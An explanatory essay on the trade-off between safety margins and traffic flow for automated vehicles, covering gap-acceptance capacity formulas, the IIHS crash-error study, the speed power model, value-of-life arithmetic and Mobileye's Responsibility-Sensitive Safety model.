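# Should Automated Vehicles Give Up Some Safety Margin to Keep Traffic Moving?

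## How a safety margin costs time, and what the dispute is about

An automated vehicle is driven by software, and some already work as robotaxis, carrying paying passengers with no driver. Like any vehicle, an automated one needs a safety margin, which is extra distance or time in case other road users or its own predictions turn out worse than expected. For example, the car ahead may brake harder than usual, or an oncoming car may be faster than it looked. A margin of two seconds is enough for most such surprises, while half a second is enough for only a few.

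Safety margins take up road space and time, and human drivers save both by following closely, taking short gaps, edging into junctions and rolling through stop signs, usually without harm. Engineers who write driving software must decide how much of this to copy. If the margins are too wide, the vehicle is overcautious and waits or stops where a competent driver would proceed, holding up the traffic behind it. Margins that are too thin lead to aggressive driving, which forces others to brake or swerve hard to avoid a crash. Assertive driving lies between the two, with the vehicle taking its turn and using available gaps promptly without forcing others into emergency action.

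### Where the time goes

Following distance is the clearest example. Traffic engineers measure it as headway, the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next. A lane with an average headway of 1.5 seconds carries 2,400 vehicles an hour, and at 2 seconds it carries 1,800.

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a single car-following model to more than ten million four-second stretches of recorded human and automated driving, then used the model to simulate traffic. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the automated vehicles kept longer headways than human drivers and lowered the flow, while at 20 and 30 metres per second they kept shorter headways and raised it. Current automated vehicles therefore reduce capacity in slow, dense traffic, when roads have none to spare. The high-speed result is less certain because the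 fast recordings of automated vehicles come largely from highways, so the type of road may partly explain the difference. Lyu and colleagues also warn against lengthening headways to cure stop-and-go waves. Whether those waves grow or fade depends on how a vehicle responds when the one ahead changes speed, and a longer gap lowers capacity without necessarily improving that response.

A wide margin also leaves room for other drivers to cut in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo to compare 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 cases of one cutting in ahead of another human nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the automated car and 9.57 metres in front of the human, and most of the difference remained at similar speeds. The Waymo car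 then slowed a little more than human drivers did to rebuild its margin, so it lost time both by keeping the margin and by restoring it. The data don't show whether people exploit the car's caution or simply trust its brakes. Cut-ins under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that drivers bully it.

A driver merging from an on-ramp must find a gap in the target lane, with enough room both ahead and behind, before the ramp ends. A vehicle that finds no gap that meets its safety margin stops at the end of the ramp. It must then join fast traffic from a standstill, which requires a larger gap than merging at speed.

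An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. US engineers rank every movement at a junction by who must yield to whom. *Unsignalized Intersections* reproduces the ranking from the national *Highway Capacity Manual*, in which a driver turning left off the main road yields to oncoming cars and to pedestrians crossing the side road, while a driver turning left out of the side road at a four-way junction yields to everybody. The more streams a driver has to wait for, the less often they all leave enough room at once, and adding a safety margin for each stream makes this even less frequent.

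At a four-way stop, no road has priority and drivers take turns. Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, note that engineers rely on empirical relationships for these intersections because the time between departures on one road depends on the traffic on the others. Hesitation causes delay, since a vehicle that waits until every other car has visibly stopped can repeatedly lose its turn to drivers who roll forward.

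The same problem occurs at crosswalks. In Axios' *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars*, Edwin Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, describes a pedestrian who steps into a crosswalk and then waits for the car to go, despite having the right of way. A car that strictly follows the rule also waits.

### The critical gap

For side roads and turns, traffic engineers describe the driver's margin with one number, the critical gap, which is the shortest gap in traffic, in seconds, that a driver will accept to merge or cross. Troutbeck and Brilon explain that a roadside observer can tell only that it lies between the longest gap the driver refused and the gap the driver took. Engineers pair the critical gap with the follow-up time, the extra time each further car in the queue needs to use the same gap.

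From these two numbers comes a formula for how many cars can leave a side road in an hour. Suppose cars on the main road arrive at random at a rate q. The share of gaps longer than t seconds is then exp(−q·t). A gap lets one car out if it lasts at least the critical gap tc, two cars if it lasts tc + tf (where tf is the follow-up time), three if it lasts tc + 2tf, and so on. Adding up those shares gives the average number of cars per gap, and multiplying by the number of gaps in an hour gives the capacity c:

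c = q·exp(−q·tc) / (1 − exp(−q·tf))

Take a main road with 1,000 vehicles an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds (inside the exponents, q is therefore 1/3.6 per second), and a follow-up time of 2.5 seconds. Drivers with a critical gap of 4.5 seconds can use 29% of the gaps, and the side road can discharge about 572 vehicles an hour. Raise the critical gap to 6.5 seconds and only 16% of the gaps will do. Capacity drops to about 328. Two seconds of extra caution have removed 43% of it, and the loss grows with the traffic on the main road:

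| Main-road flow (vehicles an hour) | Side-road capacity, critical gap 4.5 s | Side-road capacity, critical gap 6.5 s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 912 | 691 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 572 | 328 | 43% |
| 1,500 | 355 | 154 | 57% |

Most of the delay from a safety margin falls on people behind the vehicle that keeps it. If the side road is otherwise empty, a car's average wait for a usable gap is (exp(q·tc) − 1)/q − tc, which in the 1,000-vehicle example rises from between four and five seconds to nearly twelve with the longer critical gap. But if 450 cars an hour want to leave that side road, all of them get out with the shorter critical gap, while with the longer one the queue grows by about 120 cars every hour.

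The formula assumes that drivers are identical and consistent, which human drivers are not. Differences between drivers lower the true capacity, while the bunching of real traffic raises it, as do drivers who reject a gap and later accept a shorter one. Troutbeck and Brilon report simulations in which these errors offset one another, so the simple formula gives quite realistic results. A fleet of automated vehicles may fit the assumption better than people do, because every car in it can run the same driving policy (the rule or trained model that chooses the next manoeuvre). An overcautious setting would then affect every junction the fleet uses, and none of its cars would accept shorter gaps and help clear the queue.

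Human drivers also have no single critical gap for an automated car to copy. The *Highway Capacity Manual* suggests values from 4.1 to 7.3 seconds. Rahman, Moomen and Junaed (2025), in *Estimating HCM Default Parameters for Louisiana*, studied video of 26 stop-controlled junctions and found averages between 7.1 and 10.1 seconds, which they attributed to quiet side roads. An automated car that required a 6.5-second gap would accept shorter gaps than the average driver at those junctions.

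The Louisiana drivers also changed which gaps they would accept as they waited. The critical gap for right-turning drivers shrank by a little under 0.08 seconds with each gap they refused. Left-turning drivers accepted shorter gaps where the main road was busier. Drivers going straight across became slightly more hesitant with each refusal. These effects are small, and the models behind them explain less than half of the variation, but the right-turning drivers at least appear to be giving up safety margin to stop waiting, which is the trade-off in dispute.

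### The freezing robot problem

A long enough gap eventually comes on a main road, but it may never come in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the resulting "freezing robot" problem, in which the planning software finds every path forward unsafe once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, and the robot stops where it is.

The planner predicts the region where each person nearby could be over the next few seconds. Each region grows with every step into the future because no new measurement has arrived to correct the prediction. The planner then looks for a path that stays clear of every region. When the regions together cover all the available space, no such path exists. Because the planner has guarded against every movement anyone might make, it can only stand still or dodge more or less at random, which can be worse.

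Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better prediction is not enough, because even a planner that knows each person's exact path in advance can freeze. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their paths leave no opening, so the robot has to go all the way round them, although they would have parted to let it through. In one cafeteria run the robot collided with a wall while trying to make way. People get through crowds by adjusting to one another, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise treats a model of this mutual adjustment as a prerequisite for moving through a dense crowd.

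Trautman tested the idea in 488 robot runs through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at peak hours. With nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled mutual avoidance did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's movements separately, ignoring their willingness to make room, behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

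That result carries over to roads with a caveat, because a plan that relies on others to make room is safe only if they do. In a dining hall, a wrong guess usually means a bump. A car that pulls into a gap based on a prediction that the next driver will slow down depends on that driver for part of its safety margin, at a speed where a wrong guess can kill.

### What the dispute is about

In *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, Yan, König and Burgard (2024) note that researchers have asked in several papers whether automated vehicles "should sometimes trade off safety for efficiency similar to human drivers". They prefer to avoid this trade-off by having automated vehicles cooperate, an approach they tested in a simulation of an on-ramp.

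Arguments about this go wrong easily, because people use "assertive" for three different things.

Some changes save time without reducing safety, and probably no one would object to them. Suppose a car waits for a gap of 6.5 seconds before crossing because its software takes a full second to reliably measure an oncoming car's speed. If better sensing removes that second, the car can accept a gap of 5.5 seconds and still have as much time to spare after crossing as before.

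Another kind of driving accepts more risk to save time. The same car, with the same sensors, takes a 4.5-second gap in oncoming traffic instead of waiting for one of 6.5 seconds. The wait is shorter but nothing else has improved, and on the rare day when the oncoming driver is speeding, there are two fewer seconds to respond. This is the trade-off Yan and colleagues have in mind.

"Assertive" can also describe driving that breaks a traffic rule, such as rolling through a stop sign or crossing a solid line to get round a parked van. Breaking a rule doesn't always add much risk, and obeying the rules doesn't always avoid it. Crossing a solid line on an empty street is illegal but may add almost no risk, while pulling out into a short gap can add risk even when it is legal. If a company says only that its cars have become more assertive, readers can't tell which of these behaviors has changed,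 and evidence that one is harmless is not evidence about the others.

Those who would give up some margin say that overly cautious cars cause queues and create hazards for others. Olson complained of self-driving cars that frustrate other road users and get hit from behind. Some add that a car that accepted no risk could never drive. On the other side, Yan and colleagues say it is difficult to assign responsibility for a crash when an algorithm was designed to put speed ahead of safety. Others object that the person who bears the risk is often not the person who saves time, or doubt that cars should copy human driving habits, given the crashes those habits cause.

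Reducing the margin could also worsen a good safety record. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kinds of crashes that people typically report to the police. Some of that advantage presumably comes from wide margins, and some from software that is never drunk, drowsy or distracted. The figure does not separate the two, and how much margin such a car could safely give up depends on how much each contributes.

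## What copying human risk choices would cost: the insurers' study of 5,000 crashes

One way to tell these two advantages apart is to look at why human drivers crash. Some crashes happen because the driver was drunk, asleep or looking elsewhere, and software avoids those without any extra margin. Others happen because a driver who saw the road clearly chose to go too fast, and software that made the same choice would presumably crash too. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) estimated the size of each group. They concluded that automated vehicles might prevent only about a third of crashes if the vehicles made the same choices about risk as people.

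### How the study sorted the crashes

The study challenges the common assumption that removing the driver would prevent nearly all crashes. Driver error is the final failure in 94% of US crashes, but the final failure is only the last in a series of events. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a 1993 Toyota Camry that slid off a wet downhill bend and hit a utility pole. Investigators attributed the final failure to the rear tyres, which had no tread left, but also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions, although the car was near the speed limit.

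Mueller and colleagues therefore looked for every driver error that contributed to a crash. They used the case files of a federal survey of 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. Each had happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and was serious enough to bring an ambulance and a tow truck. The researchers sorted the errors into five groups:

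| Kind of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other kind of error | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong or weak evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% |
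| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, another car's speed or what its driver will do | 17% |

The last three shares overlap, because one driver can speed, misjudge a gap and then swerve badly.

For their estimate, the researchers assumed that every vehicle on the road is automated, with perfect sensors and systems that never fail. Such vehicles would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, which make up 33% of the total. The other 67% could remain, including a few that no driving policy would prevent, such as those that follow a blowout or a broken axle.

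The one-third figure could be too low or too high. If a driver was both speeding and looking at a phone, the study counts the crash among the 67%, although an attentive car going just as fast might have stopped in time. The survey also did not cover the hours after midnight, when drunk and sleepy drivers are presumably more common. Both choices lower the estimate, while the assumption of perfect sensors raises it.

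Automated vehicles can make the other kinds of error too. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) cites the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software at first had trouble identifying Herzberg at the roadside, then failed to predict that she would cross, and failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre when she did.

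### The industry's objection

The industry coalition Partners for Autonomous Vehicle Education (PAVE) replied the day the study came out. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) objects that companies can program a vehicle never to speed or break traffic laws, the two behaviours to which the study attributes 38% of crashes. PAVE combined this 38% with the third of crashes that better perception and sober driving would prevent, for a total of 72%. In a longer reply, which Automotive Fleet reported in *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the coalition said that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

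PAVE is right that the one-third figure does not predict results for a car that obeys the law, but its own 72% is an upper limit. The 38% adds speeding (23%) to illegal manoeuvres (15%), so it counts a crash twice if the driver did both. The 72% also holds only if obeying the law would have prevented all these crashes, even those in which the driver also misjudged another car. Six years later, IIHS measured a 68% reduction for Waymo, which is close to PAVE's figure but describes a small fleet among human drivers, not a fully automated road.

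The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Cicchino told reporters, according to Claims Journal (2020), that the goal was to show that self-driving cars would not bring massive safety benefits unless their makers dealt with these other errors. PAVE replied that its members were already doing so. That reply describes what companies intended in 2020 and does not refute the study's main point, which is that a company loses part of the benefit PAVE claimed if it later lets its cars speed or break rules as people do.

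Obeying the law would not be enough either. The Camry's driver was near the speed limit but still going too fast for a wet bend. Mueller calls traffic law a starting point and wants automated vehicles to also drive defensively, for example by going slower than a human would around many pedestrians or in poor visibility.

The study is much less informative about short gaps. Following too closely contributed to only 3% of crashes, as did other aggressive driving. The 17% for prediction errors includes misjudged gaps, but misjudging a gap is different from measuring it correctly and deciding to take it. A habit's share of crashes also depends on how common it is as well as how dangerous it is, so the 3% doesn't show that tailgating is safe, and we can't tell from the 23% how much risk a slightly faster car would add.

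### How deaths rise with speed

For speed, researchers have measured that second quantity directly. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson described it with what is now called the power model. If the average speed on a road changes from V0 to V1, then

fatal crashes after ÷ fatal crashes before = (V1 ÷ V0)^4

The exponent is lower for less serious crashes. Part of the explanation is that a faster car travels further before it can stop, and its energy on impact grows with the square of its speed.

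If traffic on a road speeds up by 10%, from 30 to 33 miles per hour, fatal crashes rise by 46% (1.1^4 ≈ 1.46). A driver on a ten-mile trip arrives 1 minute and 49 seconds sooner, a saving of 9%.

Nilsson's thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, found that this relation held for fatal crashes, injury crashes and the number of people injured. In *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik (2009) found that the model fit 526 estimates from 115 studies well, with smaller effects in towns than on rural roads. That difference matters for robotaxis because they do much of their driving in cities. With an exponent of 3, the same 10% increase in speed raises fatal crashes by 33%.

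Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2018), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, checked the relation against newer data and found it as strong as before. An exponential model, in which each extra mile per hour multiplies crashes by the same factor, also fitted the data very well. The most useful result for a company setting the speed of its own cars is that an individual driver's risk rises with speed about as steeply as the risk on a whole road rises with average traffic speed.

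The power model covers only speed, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of a shorter gap or a rolled stop sign. It is also based on human drivers, who react more slowly than good software.

### What a minute is worth

None of this proves that a car should never accept more risk to save time. Governments trade safety against time whenever they choose between road projects, and they assign a monetary value to both. For safety, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current US figure, for 2025, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated 2026).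 The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

In *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), the department also values an hour of personal travel at $21.80. It gives the example of an imaginary railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and where seven people have died in ten years. Each year, a bridge over the tracks would save travel time worth about $403,000 and prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million.

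The same two prices can be turned into an exchange rate for driving software. With round numbers of $20 an hour and $14 million a life:

- One minute is worth $20 ÷ 60, or about 33 cents.
- 33 cents ÷ $14 million is a death risk of about 2.4 in 100 million.

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died that year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At the official values of $14 million per life and $20 per hour of travel time, a minute of travel time is worth the same as the risk of death from driving a little over two miles. One life is worth 700,000 hours of travel time, which is 80 years, or about a lifetime.

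These prices allow a car to accept some added risk, but they set a very low limit, and it can be hard to tell whether a given manoeuvre stays under it. For example, driving ten miles at 33 miles per hour instead of 30 saves 1.8 minutes, which justifies an added death risk of only 4.3 in 100 million. At the average US rate, ten miles carry a death risk of 11 in 100 million, and a 46% increase adds about 5, so the faster trip exceeds the limit. With an exponent of 3 instead of 4, the added risk is 3.6, which is within the limit. The trip also stays within the limit with an exponent of 4 if the car is half as dangerous as the average one to begin with. By this arithmetic, a safer car may drive faster, giving up part of its safety advantage to save time.

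### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only deaths. Far more people are injured on the roads than killed, and the Department of Transportation's analyses include injuries and property damage. Subtracting those costs from the 33 cents leaves less to offset the risk of death, so the true limit is lower than 2.4 in 100 million. In most versions of the example, the faster trip would probably not be worth the risk once injuries were included.

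It also counts only the time of one person in one car, and correcting for that moves the result in the opposite direction. At the side road in the earlier example, accepting a gap of 4.5 seconds instead of 6.5 saves a lone car about seven seconds on average. That saving is worth a death risk of 0.3 in 100 million, or one death in roughly 350 million turns. But when 450 cars arrive in an hour and all wait for the longer gap, the queue grows to about 120 cars by the end of the hour. On average 60 cars are waiting, so the drivers lose about 60 hours in total, or eight minutes for each car that arrived. Saving eight minutes is worth a risk of 19 in 100 million, more than sixty times as much.

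The other half of the comparison, the risk that the shorter gap adds, is missing. A company would need records of billions of turns to show by counting deaths that the turn kills fewer than one person per 350 million attempts. It would instead have to rely on near misses, minor crashes and simulation, and its estimate could easily be wrong by more than the margin it was trying to justify.

Finally, the calculation ignores who gains and who loses. A passenger in a robotaxi saves the minute, while an oncoming motorcyclist or a pedestrian on the far side of the junction bears part of the risk and gains nothing. The result could also depend on why the passenger is travelling. California's transport department lists the federal value of travel time as $37.20 an hour for business trips and $21.80 for personal trips (Caltrans, 2026). A manoeuvre could therefore pass the test when the passenger is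 travelling for work and fail it when the passenger is going shopping, although the pedestrian would be in the same danger both times. A robotaxi driving empty to its next customer would have almost no time savings of its own to weigh against the risk.

Whether it is fair to impose such a risk on a bystander is a moral question that an exchange rate between time and risk can't settle. In practice, a company that sells quick trips also has a reason to count its passengers' minutes more carefully than the risks to other people. Elvik saw a similar weakness in letting human drivers choose their own speed and concluded that speed limits are needed.

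## Mobileye's formal line between assertive and aggressive driving

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers. RSS sets a minimum distance between vehicles. They proved that a car will not run into the car ahead if it responds correctly whenever it gets closer than this minimum and other road users behave within stated limits.

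Mobileye's researchers wanted a proof because counting crashes takes too long. A company trying to justify a 4.5-second gap would face the same obstacle. The researchers estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours and that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

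RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the model to match how people understand that duty and to be simple enough for engineers to verify that a car complies. They also wanted it to be useful, meaning the car should not drive so defensively that it blocks traffic. A car that changes lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust is careful, but in busy traffic it may wait as long as the frozen robot in the crowd.

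The model formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers must not hit the car ahead or cut in recklessly, and must take care where they can't see well. They must treat right of way as something others give, not something they take, and must avoid any crash they can without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

Suppose two cars are driving in the same lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes, and the rear car has to stop without hitting it.

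1. During the response time ρ, the rear car has not started to brake. At worst it is still accelerating at its maximum rate a, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the rear car needs at most (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min).
3. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max, so it travels at least v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops.
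4. The gap must cover the difference between the rear car's total distance and the front car's:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, because the front car is much faster, the minimum distance is zero.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_max is larger than b_min. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front one is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

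Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it brakes. If b_min is 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If b_min is 6 m/s², the rear car's braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the minimum distance to 36.3 metres.

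When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the "proper response". For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. Because the gap was still safe when the danger began, the rear car always has room to complete this response, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too short.

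RSS treats sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards another that is already alongside, it must stop moving sideways. If a car changes lanes while the car behind still has its full following distance, it has not cut in recklessly, even if the car behind later has to slow down.

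### Choosing the parameters

The proof holds for any values of the four parameters, but the minimum distance varies greatly with them. The table changes one assumption at a time for the two cars at 20 m/s. The last column shows how many cars an hour a lane would carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
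| None (ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4, b_max = 8) | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 45.0 m | 1,440 |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |

A car can follow more closely without being less safe if it really responds in 0.3 seconds, or if its software prevents it from accelerating while it works out what the car ahead is doing.

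Assuming that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s² is different, because the rear car gains eight metres only by ignoring the possibility of harder braking. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake. A very high b_max covers nearly every case but makes the car extremely defensive, and an infinite one would require it to treat every moving car as if it were stationary. They call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values.

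Raising b_min to 6 m/s² sacrifices no safety only if the car can always brake that hard. Suppose it keeps a gap of 36.3 metres but manages only 4 m/s² because its tyres have as little tread as those of the Camry in the insurers' study. In the worst case that the formula covers, it hits the car ahead, which has already stopped, at 12.7 m/s, or about 46 km/h. Harder braking also leaves less time for the vehicle behind, which may have a human driver, to react.

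At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula requires a following distance of 103 metres with a b_min of 4 and 60 metres with a b_min of 6. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that highway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres.

RSS also includes some allowances to keep traffic moving. For example, the car ahead may hide a stopped vehicle and swerve around it at the last moment. To be safe against that, a following car would always need a gap long enough to stop in, as if the car ahead were stationary. RSS instead permits a shorter gap, based on the assumption that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that assumption is wrong, the following car may hit the stopped vehicle, and under the model's definitions neither would clearly be responsible.

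### Right of way is given, not taken

At a junction or merge, one route usually has priority. A car on that route may drive normally as long as the car on the side road can still stop before entering. The car with priority does not have to slow down in case the other driver ignores a stop sign.

Priority does not entitle a car to hit someone who is already in the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green has priority but must stop, because there is enough room to do so. A driver must also stop for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light while the car is still far enough away.

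The rule also lets a car without priority pull out in front of a car that has it, provided the second car can brake in time. With the first set of values above, a car that joins the main road at 15 m/s needs the next car, travelling at 20 m/s, to be at least 67 metres behind. If it joins from a standstill, it needs 81.5 metres, or about 4.1 seconds. This gap is no longer than the shortest critical gap in the *Highway Capacity Manual*, so a car that follows RSS need not be overly cautious at junctions.

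The values of ρ and b_min in this calculation describe the driver behind. Better software lets an automated car follow more closely, but it does not shorten the gap the car needs when it pulls out in front of a person, who reacts no faster than before. The choice of b_min also sets the line between assertive and aggressive driving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes b_min as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. If engineers set it that way, a merge that complies with RSS never requires more than comfortable braking from the driver behind, whereas a value of 6 m/s² would also permit merges that force that driver to brake hard.

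Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions. In their reading, a car must not drive aggressively, but it is only permitted, not required, to drive assertively, so an overcautious car can fully comply with RSS. Because RSS sets a minimum margin but no maximum, its aim of being useful depends on the driving policy that engineers combine with it.

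They also found a gap in the right-of-way rule. If nobody may take priority and nobody has to give it, traffic stops, as when Olson's pedestrian and the waiting car each defer to the other. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore added an obligation on the group as a whole to let somebody go. This closes the logical gap, but the cars still need a way to agree on who goes first.

### Tests of traffic flow

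The least favourable result for RSS comes from a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights. In *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving*, Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2019) compared RSS with their own method, in which cars negotiate priority by radio, and with one that plans the passing order for all cars together. With RSS, the average delay was already about 20 seconds when 200 cars an hour arrived in each lane. Throughput barely changed between 400 and 800 cars an hour, which means the junction was full. Congestion set in at about 400 cars an hour with the negotiating cars and at 600 with joint planning.

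This test probably makes RSS look worse than it is, because Xing and colleagues assumed that only one car may be in the junction at a time. The 2017 definitions allow two cars through together if their routes do not cross, or if they would reach the crossing point at different times. The assumption still has some basis, because when a car can't tell which way another will turn, RSS requires it to respond to every possible route, which can rule out many harmless crossings. Hasuo suggests rules that take turn signals into account.

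The evidence on freeway following comes from recorded driving. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) reported that RSS leads to long following distances that reduce traffic efficiency. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated how automated controllers would have handled 6,146 car-following episodes from a study of drivers in Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes. They too found the original formula overly conservative. Their version replaces the maximum acceleration, *a*, with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, or zero if it was braking, and adds a small gap for stationary cars. For a car at steady speed, this is close to the 45-metre row in the table.

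The change allowed higher average speeds and shorter gaps, but it also made acceleration less stable, so Hassanin and colleagues had to adjust the controllers. RSS also made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. In most of them, the lowest time to collision (the seconds left before impact if neither car changes speed) rose on average from 1.65 seconds to 4.08 with one of the modified controllers. At least some of the delay that RSS causes therefore comes from an unnecessarily pessimistic assumption about the car's own behaviour, which engineers can remove without making more optimistic assumptions about other road users. The study covers only car-following, so it does not show whether this also holds for merges and junctions.

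Mobileye's researchers have claimed that RSS can prevent crashes without reducing traffic flow. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) proposed adding it to human-driven cars as a system that brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. Existing emergency braking acts only when a collision is a second or two away, so it does not stop a driver from following three centimetres behind another car at almost the same speed. They estimated that gentle early braking would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, and argued that traffic would keep moving because the system acts only when a driver is being careless. But if many drivers normally keep less than the RSS distance, the system would often brake and lengthen their gaps, so the effect on traffic again depends on the parameters.

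### Freedom from blame and freedom from crashes

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* states that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is largely because the model assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response. If a pedestrian steps out on red when the car is too close to stop, the car hits the pedestrian but is not responsible under RSS. A company could therefore keep a promise never to be at fault while its cars were involved in many crashes.

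Supporters reply that no stronger guarantee is possible. A car hemmed in on all sides cannot avoid a crash if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and it can only rule out that risk by staying off the road. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, a 2018 paper from outside Mobileye, accepts this argument and says that avoiding every such situation is neither meaningful nor possible. Hasuo likewise expects crashes to continue and sees the rules as contracts between road users that help to establish who is liable when someone breaks them.

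The fifth rule also requires a car to avoid a crash, even when another driver is at fault, if it can brake or swerve without endangering anyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed RSS. The proof is of little use for predicting the crash rate in today's mixed traffic, where automated cars share the road with people who never agreed to follow RSS, so that rate has to be measured separately.

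Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that RSS checks the car against each other vehicle separately and ignores how the other vehicles affect one another. A car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. The first car then helped cause the crash without breaking any rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose pairwise definitions to avoid contradictory duties, such as having to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind while braking for the car in front. This keeps the proof manageable but leaves out chain reactions.

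Another criticism is that braking rates vary with tyres, load and weather. The 2017 paper allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and for human and robotic drivers. This answers the objection only if the car can recognise the conditions, and a camera can't easily measure the grip of the car's own tyres, let alone those of the car ahead.

### Later proofs, the standard and current use

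Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving machines, to verify that two cars in the same lane do not collide if both follow the RSS rules. Their proof covers every controller that stays within the RSS limits, so engineers can change the driving style within those limits without proving safety again.

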